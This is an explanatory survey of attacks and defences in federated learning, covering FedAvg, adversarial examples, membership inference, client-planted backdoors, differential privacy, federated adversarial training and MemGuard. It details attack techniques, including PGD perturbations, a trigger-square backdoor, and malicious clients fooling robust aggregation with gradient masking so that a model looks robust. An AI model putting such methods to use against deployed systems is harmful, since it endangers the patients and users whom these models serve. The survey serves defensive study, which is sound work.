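# Test-time defences in federated learning, and training-time defences that also protect at test time

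## Federated learning, test-time attacks and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not pool. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to work out how the model should change, and a central server combines these changes, called updates, into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since phones hold photos and typed text that would improve many models but are often too private to collect. Google has used federated learning to train next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, and Apple has used it for its QuickType keyboard and for speech recognition in Siri. *Toward provably private learning from federated data*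 (2026) lists these uses, along with federations of hospitals that train on medical records and of banks that train fraud detectors.

Federated learning removes the need to copy raw records into a central store, but it does not by itself protect the trained model. An attacker can still feed the model manipulated inputs, probe it for traces of the training data, or exploit behaviour that a dishonest client planted in it. Researchers have developed many defences against such attacks, mostly for a developer who has all the training data in one place.

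### One round of federated averaging

Most federations combine updates by federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues proposed. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still ranks it as the most widely used algorithm. Suppose several hospitals want a classifier that labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "healthy". Training proceeds in rounds of four steps each.

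1. Broadcast: the server chooses the clients for round t and sends them the current model weights, w_t.
2. Local training: each chosen client k runs stochastic gradient descent on its own n_k X-rays. It takes a small batch, computes which direction of change in the weights would reduce the error, moves a short step in that direction, and carries on until it has gone through its data a set number of times.
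3. Upload: the client sends back its new weights, w_{t+1}^k. The X-rays stay where they are.
4. Weighted average: the server computes

   w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_{t+1}^k

   where n is the number of X-rays that the participating clients hold between them.

If three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 X-rays, their models count for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the average. Each client can instead send only its update, which is the difference between its new weights and w_t. The server gets the same result by adding the average update to w_t. Most defences against malicious clients act on these updates.

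McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two neural networks gives a bad network when the two start from different random weights. When both started from the same weights, as they do in every round of federated averaging, the average did better on a digit-recognition task than either network alone. Clients train locally for a long stretch before each averaging step because communication is usually the bottleneck on phones. Federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which clients send a single gradient step each time.

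Client datasets usually differ. One hospital may treat mostly children, and another may own a scanner that produces darker images. Such data is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and McMahan and colleagues treat it as a defining feature of federated learning. These differences make defence harder, because an honest client with unusual patients can send an update that looks suspicious.

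### Phones, hospitals and who sees the model

A federation of a hundred million phones runs much the same algorithm as a federation of five hospitals but faces rather different attackers. In their survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019, revised 2021), Avent, Kairouz and colleagues call these settings cross-device and cross-silo, respectively. The figures below are orders of magnitude from that survey.

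| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clients | Phones and other consumer devices | Hospitals, banks and other organisations |
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion, of which 50 to 5,000 join a given round | 2 to 100 |
| Participation | Usually one round at most per model | Most or all rounds |
| Who sees the model during training | Each selected device, in the round it joins | Every member, round after round |
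| Who holds the finished model | Possibly hundreds of millions of devices | The member organisations |

In cross-device federated learning, an attacker who controls one phone may get only one chance to interfere with training, and thousands of other phones dilute the attempt. An attacker inside one of five hospitals in a cross-silo system can interfere in every round, observe how the shared model changes and adjust. The cross-silo server can at least identify its clients, whereas a cross-device server generally cannot determine whether a given phone has taken part before.

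The broadcast step also matters after training. A white-box attacker holds the model's parameters, while a query-only (or black-box) attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. A developer who keeps a model on a private server can hope that attackers will be limited to queries. In federated learning, the server sends the parameters to the clients, so Avent and colleagues expect white-box access to be the common case. Some attackers may still have limited access. Someone who controls a single phone during training may see only one intermediate version of the model, and someone who partly compromises a phone with the finished model on it may only be able to query it.

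A client's update can reveal a good deal to the server about the data behind it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes attacks that recover nearly perfect copies of training images from updates alone. Secure aggregation addresses this with a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. In one common construction, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum. However, a server that cannot read individual updates also cannot inspect them for signs of tampering.

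### Three attacks on the X-ray classifier

Training-time attacks on machine learning change the data or updates from which the model learns. Test-time attacks, which NIST (2025) calls deployment-time attacks, target the finished model through the inputs people give it or the information it reveals. If a hospital tries to ruin the shared classifier by sending random numbers instead of honest updates, that is a purely training-time attack. The three threats below all take effect at test time.

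An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it; using one is evasion. Take an X-ray x that shows pneumonia, with the correct label y. The attacker looks for a change v to the pixels that makes the model's error as large as possible while staying too small for a radiologist to notice:

maximise ℓ(w; x + v, y) subject to ‖v‖ ≤ r

Here ℓ is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, w is the model's weights, and r is the largest change the attacker allows. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and use it to adjust v in small steps that increase the loss, shrinking v whenever its size exceeds r. The altered X-ray looks the same, but the classifier outputs "healthy". An attacker without the weights has to estimate the gradient from many queries, or build a substitute model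 and hope that the same change fools both.

Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a given record was in the training data. Query access to the model can be enough. Suppose an attacker has a copy of someone's X-ray and submits it to a classifier, which returns "pneumonia" with 99.9 per cent confidence, while similar X-rays from other people score around 90. Models tend to fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones, so the high score is evidence that this X-ray was in the training data. If all the training X-rays came from tuberculosis wards, the attacker has also learnt something about the person's medical history.

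A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears at test time on inputs with a chosen trigger. For example, a dishonest hospital could add a small white square to one corner of X-rays that show pneumonia, label them "healthy" and train on them along with its ordinary data. Its update carries this association into the shared model, and anyone who later adds the square to an X-ray gets the answer "healthy". The classifier works as well as before on ordinary X-rays, so a routine accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. The hospital could also write the malicious update directly, without using mislabelled data, which gives it more freedom.

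Backdoors therefore belong to both groups, because they are planted in training and do harm at test time. NIST describes them as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data. The white square does require both, but Avent and colleagues also describe semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a feature that occurs naturally. For example, a model might learn to classify all green cars as birds. In the hospital case, the trigger might be the look of images from one make of scanner. The attacker then doesn't need to alter any input at test time.

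### Why test-time defences depend on how training works

Avent and colleagues note that making predictions with a deployed model is largely the same process whether the developer trained it in a data centre or across a federation. They still discuss test-time attacks, for two reasons. An attacker can use access to training to prepare an attack at test time, as with a backdoor. And many defences against test-time attacks are applied during training, which federation changes.

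Adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples, is hard to use in federated learning. The developer generates adversarial examples against the current model throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. In a federation, only the clients have the data needed to generate these examples, and a phone has little spare computing power and may take part only once. Many backdoor defences are also hard to use because they require someone to examine the training data or hold a clean sample that resembles it, and the server can do neither. A defence that acts only on the finished model's outputs avoids both problems, but it may be of little use against an attacker who received the weights in a broadcast.

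A server that fears malicious clients can limit how far each update moves the model and then add random noise to the sum of the updates. Avent and colleagues point out that privacy researchers use the same procedure to train models with a formal privacy guarantee. A federation that adopts it to defend against malicious clients may therefore also get some protection for the finished model, provided that the noise is large enough to make the guarantee meaningful. The amount of noise needed depends on the definition of differential privacy.

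### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one contribution to a dataset can affect what comes out of a computation. Let A be a randomised procedure, such as the training of the X-ray classifier, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single unit, e.g. one patient's record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

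P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose S is the event "the trained model gives this patient's X-ray a confidence above 99 per cent", and that this would happen in 10 per cent of training runs without the patient's record. With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so with the record it can happen in at most 16.5 per cent of runs, plus δ. An attacker who observes the event therefore learns little about whether the patient took part. Smaller values of ε give more protection. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), analysts typically choose a value below 1 for simple statistics but usually accept values up to 10 in deep learning. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the inequality rules out very little unless the event was extremely rare without the record.

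The term δ allows the inequality to fail by a small amount. The usual recommendation is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records in the dataset. This is because the definition permits a procedure that exposes each record outright with probability δ. Such a procedure would expose δn records on average, and this number should be well below one. Published values of ε also depend on what "differ in a single unit" means. It can mean adding or removing a unit, or replacing one with an arbitrary different unit. For the same ε, the guarantee under replacement is roughly twice as strong.

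The unit that DP protects matters even more. Record-level DP protects one record, such as an X-ray, while client-level DP protects everything that one client holds. Avent and colleagues call client-level DP the stronger notion because a client may contribute many records. When the clients are phones, each one roughly corresponds to a person, so client-level protection is the natural aim. A hospital, however, has thousands of patients, most of whom would be content with protection for their own records. With only five hospitals, it would also be hard to hide one hospital's whole contribution and still learn much from it.

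Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, argue that some randomness is unavoidable because no perfectly accurate, deterministic method can meet the requirements of a sound privacy definition. If a hospital publishes its exact number of pneumonia cases before and after admitting one patient, the difference reveals whether that patient has pneumonia. DP still allows people to learn general facts. A model that links a certain shadow to pneumonia will apply this link to people who never contributed an X-ray, and DP does not count that as a breach.

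In training, the standard way to achieve DP is to clip and then add noise. Noise of a given size can hide only a contribution of limited size, and nothing limits the size of a neural network's update in advance. Clipping imposes a limit c on its length:

u ← u · min(1, c / ‖u‖)

With a clipping threshold of c = 1, the server scales an update of length 5 down to length 1 and leaves an update of length 0.4 unchanged. It then sums the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to c. This gives client-level protection. Record-level protection requires each client to clip the gradient of each example during local training.

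In central DP, clients must also trust the server to add noise properly to the combined update and to keep the raw updates to itself. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) identify verifying such server-side guarantees as one of the obstacles to wider adoption. Google's newer system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, runs on trusted execution environments, hardware that can prove to outsiders which code a machine is running.

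In local DP, each client adds noise before it sends anything, so it doesn't have to trust anyone. This requires more noise overall, because each message has to be safe by itself. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes an intermediate option in which each client adds a small amount of noise, and only the total is large enough for the guarantee. If 100 clients each add noise with a hundredth of the required variance, the sum contains exactly as much noise as a trusted server would have added. Individual updates are not well hidden, so this scheme has to be combined with secure aggregation or a similar protection.

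Three properties of DP matter for the finished model. Composition means that several differentially private computations on the same data are together still differentially private, with ε and δ no larger than the sums of their separate values. Group privacy means that a guarantee for one unit implies a weaker one for any group of units, which weakens by a calculable amount as the group grows. The post-processing property ensures that nothing anyone computes from a differentially private model alone can weaken its guarantee.

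Composition lets a server track the privacy loss over hundreds or thousands of rounds, and group privacy matters when several malicious clients work together. Post-processing carries the privacy guarantee from training over to test time, because it covers anything computed from the model, including predictions and the results of any number of queries or of inspecting the weights directly.

### What it means for a training-time defence to cover a test-time threat

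This raises two questions. Do test-time defences built for centralised training still work when the data stay with the clients? And when does a defence against malicious clients during training, especially clipping and noise with a DP guarantee, also protect the finished model at test time?

A training-time defence covers a test-time threat when its guarantee, or its measured effect, limits that threat on the finished model without any further defence. A guarantee holds against every attacker within its assumptions, while a measured effect holds only for the attacks that someone has tried. A defence that covers one threat, such as membership inference, may do nothing about another, such as adversarial examples. Secure aggregation covers none of the three threats. It hides each hospital's update from the server, but the server arrives at essentially the same weights as it would have without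 the protocol, so attacks that query the finished classifier are just as effective.

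## Adversarial training when the data stays with the clients

Adversarial examples fool federated models as easily as centrally trained ones. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one classifier centrally and another across clients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The central model labelled 94 per cent of the test images correctly and the federated one 86 per cent. Under a white-box attack, both scored zero. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that undefended federated models score close to zero even when attackers work from a substitute model.

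Adversarial training has withstood strong attacks better than other defences. It also prepares the model for white-box attacks, which federation makes more likely.

### Projected gradient descent

Adversarial training replaces the usual objective with a nested one:

min_w (1/n) Σ_i max_{‖v_i‖∞ ≤ r} ℓ(w; x_i + v_i, y_i)

The inner problem is the attacker's search for the most damaging change v_i, now run on every training X-ray x_i. The outer problem is to choose weights w that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. The norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so r limits the change to each pixel separately.

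Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within r of it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss: x ← x + α · sign(∇_x ℓ).
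4. If a pixel is now more than r away from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.

The developer updates the weights on the altered images and then attacks the next batch from scratch. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10, with K = 10 steps of size α = 2/255 and a limit of r = 8/255. On a colour scale of 0 to 255, each value can therefore change by at most 8. Four steps in one direction reach the limit, and the other six let the attack change direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a variant that needs less computation, takes a single step of size r.

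Researchers report each model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly after an attack. Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack, and is usually higher under a one-step attack than under PGD with many steps.

### The federated version

In a federation, each client k solves the inner problem on its own data. Its local objective is

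F_k(w) = (1/n_k) Σ_{i on client k} max_{‖v_i‖∞ ≤ r} ℓ(w; x_i + v_i, y_i)

and the federation minimises Σ_k (n_k / n) · F_k(w). Every image has its own inner problem, so no client needs anyone else's data to solve it, and the weighted sum equals the centralised objective exactly. A round looks like ordinary federated averaging, except that clients run PGD on each batch before they update the weights. Averaging still works, at least in the simple case. Shah and colleagues trained two models adversarially from the same starting weights on similar data, and the average of the two had a lower loss than either, on clean and on attacked images.

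The two procedures would be equivalent if clients sent the server one gradient at a time. In federated averaging, however, clients train for one or more local epochs (passes over their own data) before the server averages their models. During that time, each client attacks its own version of the model, and these versions increasingly differ.

### Few passes, an unknown bound and weak devices

Adversarial training needs more passes over the data than ordinary training. With five clients and one local epoch per round, Shah and colleagues needed about 300 rounds for ordinary training and about 800 for adversarial training. Five hospitals could take part in 800 rounds, but a phone usually joins only one.

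In *FAT*, the first study of federated adversarial training, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) tested a setting closer to the phone setting. They used handwritten characters from 3,500 users and picked three users in each of 2,500 rounds, so each user took part about twice on average. Training failed to converge when clients attacked half or all of each batch from the start. It converged when clients attacked only a tenth of each batch for the first 200 rounds and 80 per cent after that. Switching at round 400 instead slowed convergence considerably. The researchers had to find this schedule by trial and error, and they point out that not every federation can run such a search, because nobody has ready access to the data.

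The bound r raises a similar problem. If it is too small, a real attacker will exceed it, and if it is too large, clients train on images whose content has changed, such as X-rays in which the shadow that indicates disease has gone. A suitable value depends on the images. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Zizzo and colleagues used 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.15 for pictures of clothing and about 0.03 for CIFAR-10. They could look at the images before choosing a bound, but the server in a real federation cannot. Even a well-chosen bound mostly protects against the type of change used in training, so a model trained to resist small pixel changes may still fail on a rotated image.

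Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires another of each. K steps therefore multiply the computation per batch by about K + 1. With K = 10 the factor is 11, so five local epochs take as much computation as 55 ordinary ones. A phone that needs one minute for an ordinary epoch would take 55 minutes instead of five. The extra rounds increase the total further. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, 800 rounds at 11 times the computation come to roughly 29 times the computation of 300 ordinary rounds.

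Clients can reduce the computation in several ways, each with a drawback. *FAT* attacks only part of each batch, and attacking half of it lowers the factor from 11 to 6. *SAFE* (2026), a federated system for brain-computer interfaces, uses FGSM to limit its clients' computation, which lowers the factor to 2. Training with FGSM can greatly reduce robustness, however. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) reports centralised tests on CIFAR-10 in which a model trained on PGD examples reached 47 per cent robust accuracy and one trained on FGSM examples reached 27 per cent, although both were tested against FGSM.

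Another option is to leave the weaker clients out of adversarial training. In *RobQFL*, El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues (2025) simulated 15 clients that trained small quantum neural networks on 8-by-8-pixel images. When 20 to 50 per cent of the clients trained adversarially, accuracy under weak and moderate attacks rose by about 15 percentage points, and clean accuracy fell by less than 2. They also gave different clients different bounds. Very large bounds helped only when every client trained adversarially, while a moderate mix was best once at least three quarters of them did. The models were tiny and the images came from only three classes, so these percentages may not hold for a chest X-ray classifier.

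### Why client models drift apart

Federated averaging already has trouble with non-IID data, and adversarial training makes this worse. Suppose hospital A sees mostly pneumonia patients and hospital B mostly healthy ones. Both start the round with the same weights, but after a few batches A's model leans towards "pneumonia" and B's towards "healthy". PGD then finds the input changes that best fool each hospital's own model. Each hospital corrects weaknesses that are partly peculiar to its own copy, which moves the copies further apart and makes the next adversarial examples differ even more. The averaged model may not resist either hospital's adversarial examples well.

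Shah and colleagues measured how far client models drifted apart by comparing their internal representations with a similarity score between 0 and 1. The models drifted further apart under adversarial training than under ordinary training, mostly in the layers near the output, and further with 50 local epochs than with 20. More local training raised robust accuracy quickly at first, but accuracy later fell. In *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that the distance between each client's weights and the average grew with the strength of the attack used in training. This is a problem because developers normally make a model more robust by training it against a stronger attack.

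Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, trace part of the drift to the labels alone. For example, pneumonia patients and healthy people may be equally likely to produce a particular ambiguous X-ray. The correct probability of pneumonia for that X-ray is then 0.9 at client A, where 90 per cent of X-rays show pneumonia, but 0.1 at client B, where only 10 per cent do. Two perfectly trained local models would therefore disagree. Chen and colleagues prove that as the clients get more data, the variance between such models approaches a value above zero.

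### Adaptations from 2020 to 2023

The early remedies changed how long clients train, how the server weights them, or what loss they minimise. *FAT* kept plain averaging and controlled only the mix of clean and adversarial images.

Shah and colleagues proposed FedDynAT, which starts with many local epochs per round and reduces the number as training goes on. Early rounds make fast progress, and later rounds, when drift does the most harm, stay short. FedDynAT also penalises a client for changing the weights that matter most to other clients. With five clients, it reached 66.8 per cent clean and 35.9 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 rounds, about the same as plain federated adversarial training after 800. Most of the gain seems to come from the schedule. When training was limited to 50 rounds, robust accuracy was 27.8 per cent for the plain method, 34.8 per cent with the schedule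 alone and 35.3 per cent with both the schedule and the penalty.

FedDynAT reduces communication much more than computation. One of its schedules starts at 50 local epochs and halves that number every five rounds, so each client runs roughly 500 epochs of adversarial training in the first 30 rounds. This is feasible for a hospital with its own graphics cards but not for a phone.

In Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT), by Zhu and colleagues, each client sends the server its model weights and its loss on adversarial examples. The server then counts the clients with the lowest losses more heavily, typically 1.2 times as much as the rest. On skewed CIFAR-10 data, this raised clean accuracy from 58.1 to 63.4 per cent, and robust accuracy from 29.2 to 31.7 per cent under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks. Results got worse when Zhu and colleagues favoured clients with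 high losses instead. Scaffold, an older method that corrects for drift in ordinary federated learning, did nearly as well without reweighting (61.4 and 31.0 per cent).

One concern with SFAT is that a hospital with unusual patients will tend to have a high loss and so count for less. Zhu and colleagues found in one experiment that the favoured client changed from round to round, which reduces this concern. The server also has to trust the losses that clients report, so a dishonest client could gain influence by claiming a very low loss.

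CalFAT changes the local loss instead. During training, each client adds the logarithm of each class's local frequency to the model's score for that class. At hospital A this lowers the score for "pneumonia" by about 0.1 and the score for "healthy" by 2.3, so the network has to learn a higher score for "healthy" to classify healthy X-rays correctly. The network's own scores then reflect how well an X-ray fits each class, which is the same at both hospitals, and in theory the local models converge. The proof assumes that each class looks alike at every hospital, which would not hold if one hospital's scanner produced darker images.

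In Zhang and colleagues' method, Decision Boundary based Federated Adversarial Training (DBFAT), each client counts the PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify each image. It gives more weight to images that need few steps, because they lie close to the boundary between classes. The client also keeps its local model's predictions on attacked images close to the global model's predictions on clean ones, because the global model has learned from every client's data. Zhang and colleagues report that DBFAT beat the methods they compared it with, on both evenly split and skewed data.

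They also compared earlier methods, combining five kinds of adversarial training with four federated algorithms on skewed CIFAR-10 data. Across the 20 combinations, clean accuracy ranged from 42 to 62 per cent, but robust accuracy, averaged over four attacks, ranged only from 26.5 to 29.2 per cent. CalFAT's results follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 47.0 to 64.7 per cent compared with plain federated PGD training, but robust accuracy rose only from 26.7 to 31.1 per cent against a 20-step PGD attack and from 22.5 to 22.9 per cent under AutoAttack. The exception was a set of house-number photographs on which plain PGD training had barely learned the task. There CalFAT raised clean accuracy from 20 to 84 per cent and AutoAttack accuracy from 14 to 33 per cent. So these methods work well when skewed data has disrupted training, but they do much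 less to improve the robustness of a model that already trains reasonably well.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly keep the basic method of local attacks followed by averaging, and apply it to new tasks or let clients differ. *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) uses it to train models that trace thin instruments in X-ray video. The adversarial examples are partly meant to help the models cope with natural variation between hospitals, by standing in for differences that a client's own data doesn't contain.

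*Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) replaces PGD on pixels with a trained generator that perturbs the model's internal representation of the input. The experiments compare one generator shared by all clients with a separate one for each. The ten clients have heavily skewed data and all take part in 100 rounds. The paper also reports worst-client accuracy, the accuracy at the client where the model performs worst. This is sensible because Zizzo and colleagues had already found that clients with low clean accuracy also tended to have low robust accuracy, and an average can hide a client, such as a hospital, where both are low.

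In *Lorica* (2025), 15 clients fine-tune personalised models, and each client tests on data with the same mix of classes as its training data. This test suits a hospital that will use the model only on its own patients, but it is less informative about a single model shared by all clients. One baseline, a federated version of PGD training, scored 40.5 per cent on clean images and 43.9 per cent under a PGD attack. This result is suspicious because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a worst-case attack cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images.

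In El Maouaki and colleagues' quantum models, robustness roughly halved when nearly all of each client's images came from one class. The most detailed recent figures on skewed data come from Dang and colleagues, who tried to remove the skew.

### Sharing a small common dataset

Dang and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from each of the ten classes as a shared pool and divided the other 40,000 training images among the clients. In the hardest setting, each of ten clients held a single class. Each client received a random part of the pool and ran adversarial training with seven PGD steps on its pooled and private images together. The clients also trained on images with random noise and softened the labels slightly.

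| CIFAR-10, ten clients | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class per client, no sharing | 11.0% | 1.6% | 11% |
| One class per client, half the pool shared | 67.4% | 41.2% | 48% |
| Two classes per client, no sharing | 57.8% | 54.0% | 59% |
| Two classes per client, half the pool shared | 85.0% | 64.0% | 67% |

Without sharing, the one-class federation did no better than guessing. In a separate experiment with five clients holding two classes each, sharing a tenth of the pool produced most of the improvement. It raised clean accuracy from 26.7 to 62.4 per cent and robust accuracy against FGSM from 24.5 to 50.9 per cent. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.6 per cent when 90 per cent of the pool was shared.

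The direction of this effect is believable, because the pool gives every client examples of every class and so addresses the cause of the drift. But the robust accuracies are probably too high. Dang and colleagues add random noise to the test images, which disrupts the attacker's carefully chosen changes, but an attacker who knows about the noise can allow for it, for instance by averaging gradients over many noisy copies of an image. Some of their robust accuracies are also higher than the clean accuracies. With ten clients and evenly split data, they report 66 per cent on clean images and 77 per cent under PGD.

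Their claim to beat CalFAT needs similar caution. They report clean accuracy of 68.5 per cent, against 64.7 for CalFAT. They give their own robust accuracy as 50.2 per cent in one place and 54.7 in another, against 35.0 for CalFAT. The CalFAT figures match those Chen and colleagues published, which came from clients with no shared data.

Whether data sharing preserves the privacy that federated learning promises depends on where the shared pool comes from. In the experiment, it came from the training set. If hospitals did the same, some patients' X-rays would go to every other member, and for those patients the federation would offer no more privacy than a central database. With ten clients and half the pool shared, each client trains on 5,000 shared images and 4,000 private ones, so more than half of its data is no longer private. A comparison with a model trained on the pool alone would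 show how much the private data still contributes.

Smaller pools are easier to justify. A tenth of the pool is 1,000 images in total, and a group of hospitals might well find that many patients willing to consent, or use a public collection of X-rays. The promise then holds for everyone else. The pool in the experiment came from the same source as the private data, but a public collection may not resemble the hospitals' own patients, so the benefit in practice could be smaller.

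### Malicious clients

A dishonest client can sabotage adversarial training and leave a model that works well until someone attacks it. Zizzo and colleagues tested this with 51 clients and evenly split data. The server used robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. They tried three rules:

- Krum picks the single update that lies closest to its neighbours.
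- Trimmed Mean averages, for each weight, only the values near the median.
- Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then applies Trimmed Mean to them.

The experiments used the largest number of attackers each rule is designed to tolerate, which is 24 of the 51 clients for Krum and Trimmed Mean and 12 for Bulyan.

Against Trimmed Mean and Bulyan, the attackers estimated the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates and sent values 1 to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Many honest clients send updates that are just as far from it, so the malicious ones don't stand out. On handwritten digits, Trimmed Mean's robust accuracy fell from 92.8 to 46.2 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.0 to 94.0. The 46.2 was the highest value during training, and robust accuracy quickly dropped further. Bulyan kept a robust accuracy of 79.0 per cent, though against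 half as many attackers. A server that monitors only clean accuracy would detect the small drop in clean accuracy but miss the loss of about half the model's robust accuracy.

The attack on Krum was more devious because it made the model appear robust. Krum adopts one client's update outright, so an attacker whose update is chosen controls the model for that round. The attackers trained a model whose outputs are so extreme that the gradient with respect to the pixels almost vanishes, so PGD has no direction to follow and fails. They changed only the layer with the fewest weights, because Krum would otherwise have rejected the update as too far from the others. On handwritten digits, the model's robust accuracy under the standard PGD test was 82.0 per cent, the same as without attackers. It fell to 0.3 per cent when Zizzo and colleagues scaled down the model's outputs before computing the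 gradient. Testing the finished model with standard PGD is therefore not enough if some clients may be hostile.

Non-IID data would probably make these problems worse, because the first attack stays within the spread of honest updates, and adversarial training on such data widens that spread. Robust aggregation rules of this kind also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

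### The gap to centralised training

The two earliest studies give the clearest comparisons with centralised adversarial training. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. The rows use different bounds and attacks, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Study and data | Clients | Centralised | Federated, even split | Federated, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 51 | 75.2 / 38.6 | 70.3 / 35.6 | – |
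| Zizzo and colleagues, clothing | 51 | 89.3 / 80.4 | 88.7 / 69.4 | – |
| Zizzo and colleagues, handwriting by user | 3,500 | 82.1 / 37.2 | – | 72.3 / 33.7 |
| Shah and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 75 / 42 | 74.5 / 42 | 67 / 36 |
| Shah and colleagues, handwriting | 5 | 84.5 / 72 | 84 / 72 | 84 / 58 |

With five clients and evenly split data, there is practically no gap. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, skewed data lowered robust accuracy by 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on handwriting data. Clean accuracy on the handwriting data hardly changed, so the loss would again go unnoticed without an attack test.

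The CIFAR-10 results are poor mainly because adversarial training works poorly even on centralised data. Shah and colleagues' centralised model had 88 per cent clean accuracy with ordinary training and 75 per cent with adversarial training, and an attacker could still fool the adversarially trained model on 58 per cent of images. Federated training on skewed client data lowered clean accuracy by another 8 points and robust accuracy by 6. A hospital federation that manages the drift can expect to come fairly close to what a central developer would get, but even that protection is modest.

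There is much less evidence for phones. In the table, only the experiment with 3,500 users resembles a cross-device federation, and its robust accuracy of 33.7 per cent is 3.5 points below the centralised figure. The two models used different optimisers, which makes the comparison less reliable. Both figures come from a PGD attack of at most 40 steps. When Zizzo and colleagues used 100 steps and 40 random starting points, robust accuracy dropped by a further 10 to 20 per cent for all their models on this dataset, and they could not yet explain why the drop was so large.

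## Defences that assume the attacker can only query the model

Many defences built for centralised training limit what an attacker can learn from a model's outputs. They help only against attackers who are restricted to querying the model, but every client that receives the model in a broadcast is a potential white-box attacker.

*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares attackers in centralised and federated learning. The typical attacker on a centrally trained model is a customer who sees the finished model's outputs. In a federation, the likely attackers are the server and the other clients, who can compute gradients as well as outputs and follow the model through many versions.

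### Who can still only query

Suppose five hospitals train the X-ray classifier together and offer it to outside clinics through a website. One of the hospitals leaves halfway through training. Three kinds of attacker then have different access to the finished model.

| Attacker | What the attacker holds | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Current member | The exact weights of the finished model | Run the model privately and compute its gradients |
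| Former member | Weights from an earlier round | Use the old copy as a substitute for the finished model |
| Outside clinic | Only the answers on the website | Send queries, or train a substitute from scratch |

A query-only defence can work as intended against the clinic, but it fails completely against a current member if it acts only on the website's answers. Its effectiveness against a former member is somewhere in between, depending on how much the model has changed since that hospital left.

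### Masking the confidence scores

Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, proposed a defence against membership inference that leaves the model as it is and alters its answers. They had a common attack in mind, in which the attacker trains a second classifier to read the model's confidence scores and output "member" or "non-member". To get training examples for it, the attacker builds an imitation of the model on similar data, and so knows which records that imitation has seen. Because the attacker relies on a classifier, adversarial examples can fool it. MemGuard makes small changes to the scores for exactly this purpose:

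1. The defender trains a membership classifier g of its own. For a list of scores s, g(s) is the estimated probability that the record was in the training data. The attacker's classifier may be different, but changes that fool one classifier often fool others.
2. For each query, the defender looks for the smallest change r that makes g(s + r) equal to 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. The new scores must still add up to 1, and the same class must keep the highest score.
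3. The defender adds r with probability p = min(B / ‖r‖₁, 1) and otherwise returns the true scores. Here ‖r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the scores, and B is the average distortion that the defender will accept.

For example, the classifier may give an X-ray 99.9 per cent for "pneumonia" and 0.1 per cent for "healthy", while g outputs 0.5 when the scores are 90 and 10 per cent. Each score has to move by 0.099, so ‖r‖₁ is 0.198. With B = 0.1, the defender makes this change about half the time. If the defender chose at random for every query, an attacker could send the same X-ray repeatedly, see both answers and work out which was true. MemGuard therefore bases the choice on a hash of the image, so the same X-ray always gets the same answer.

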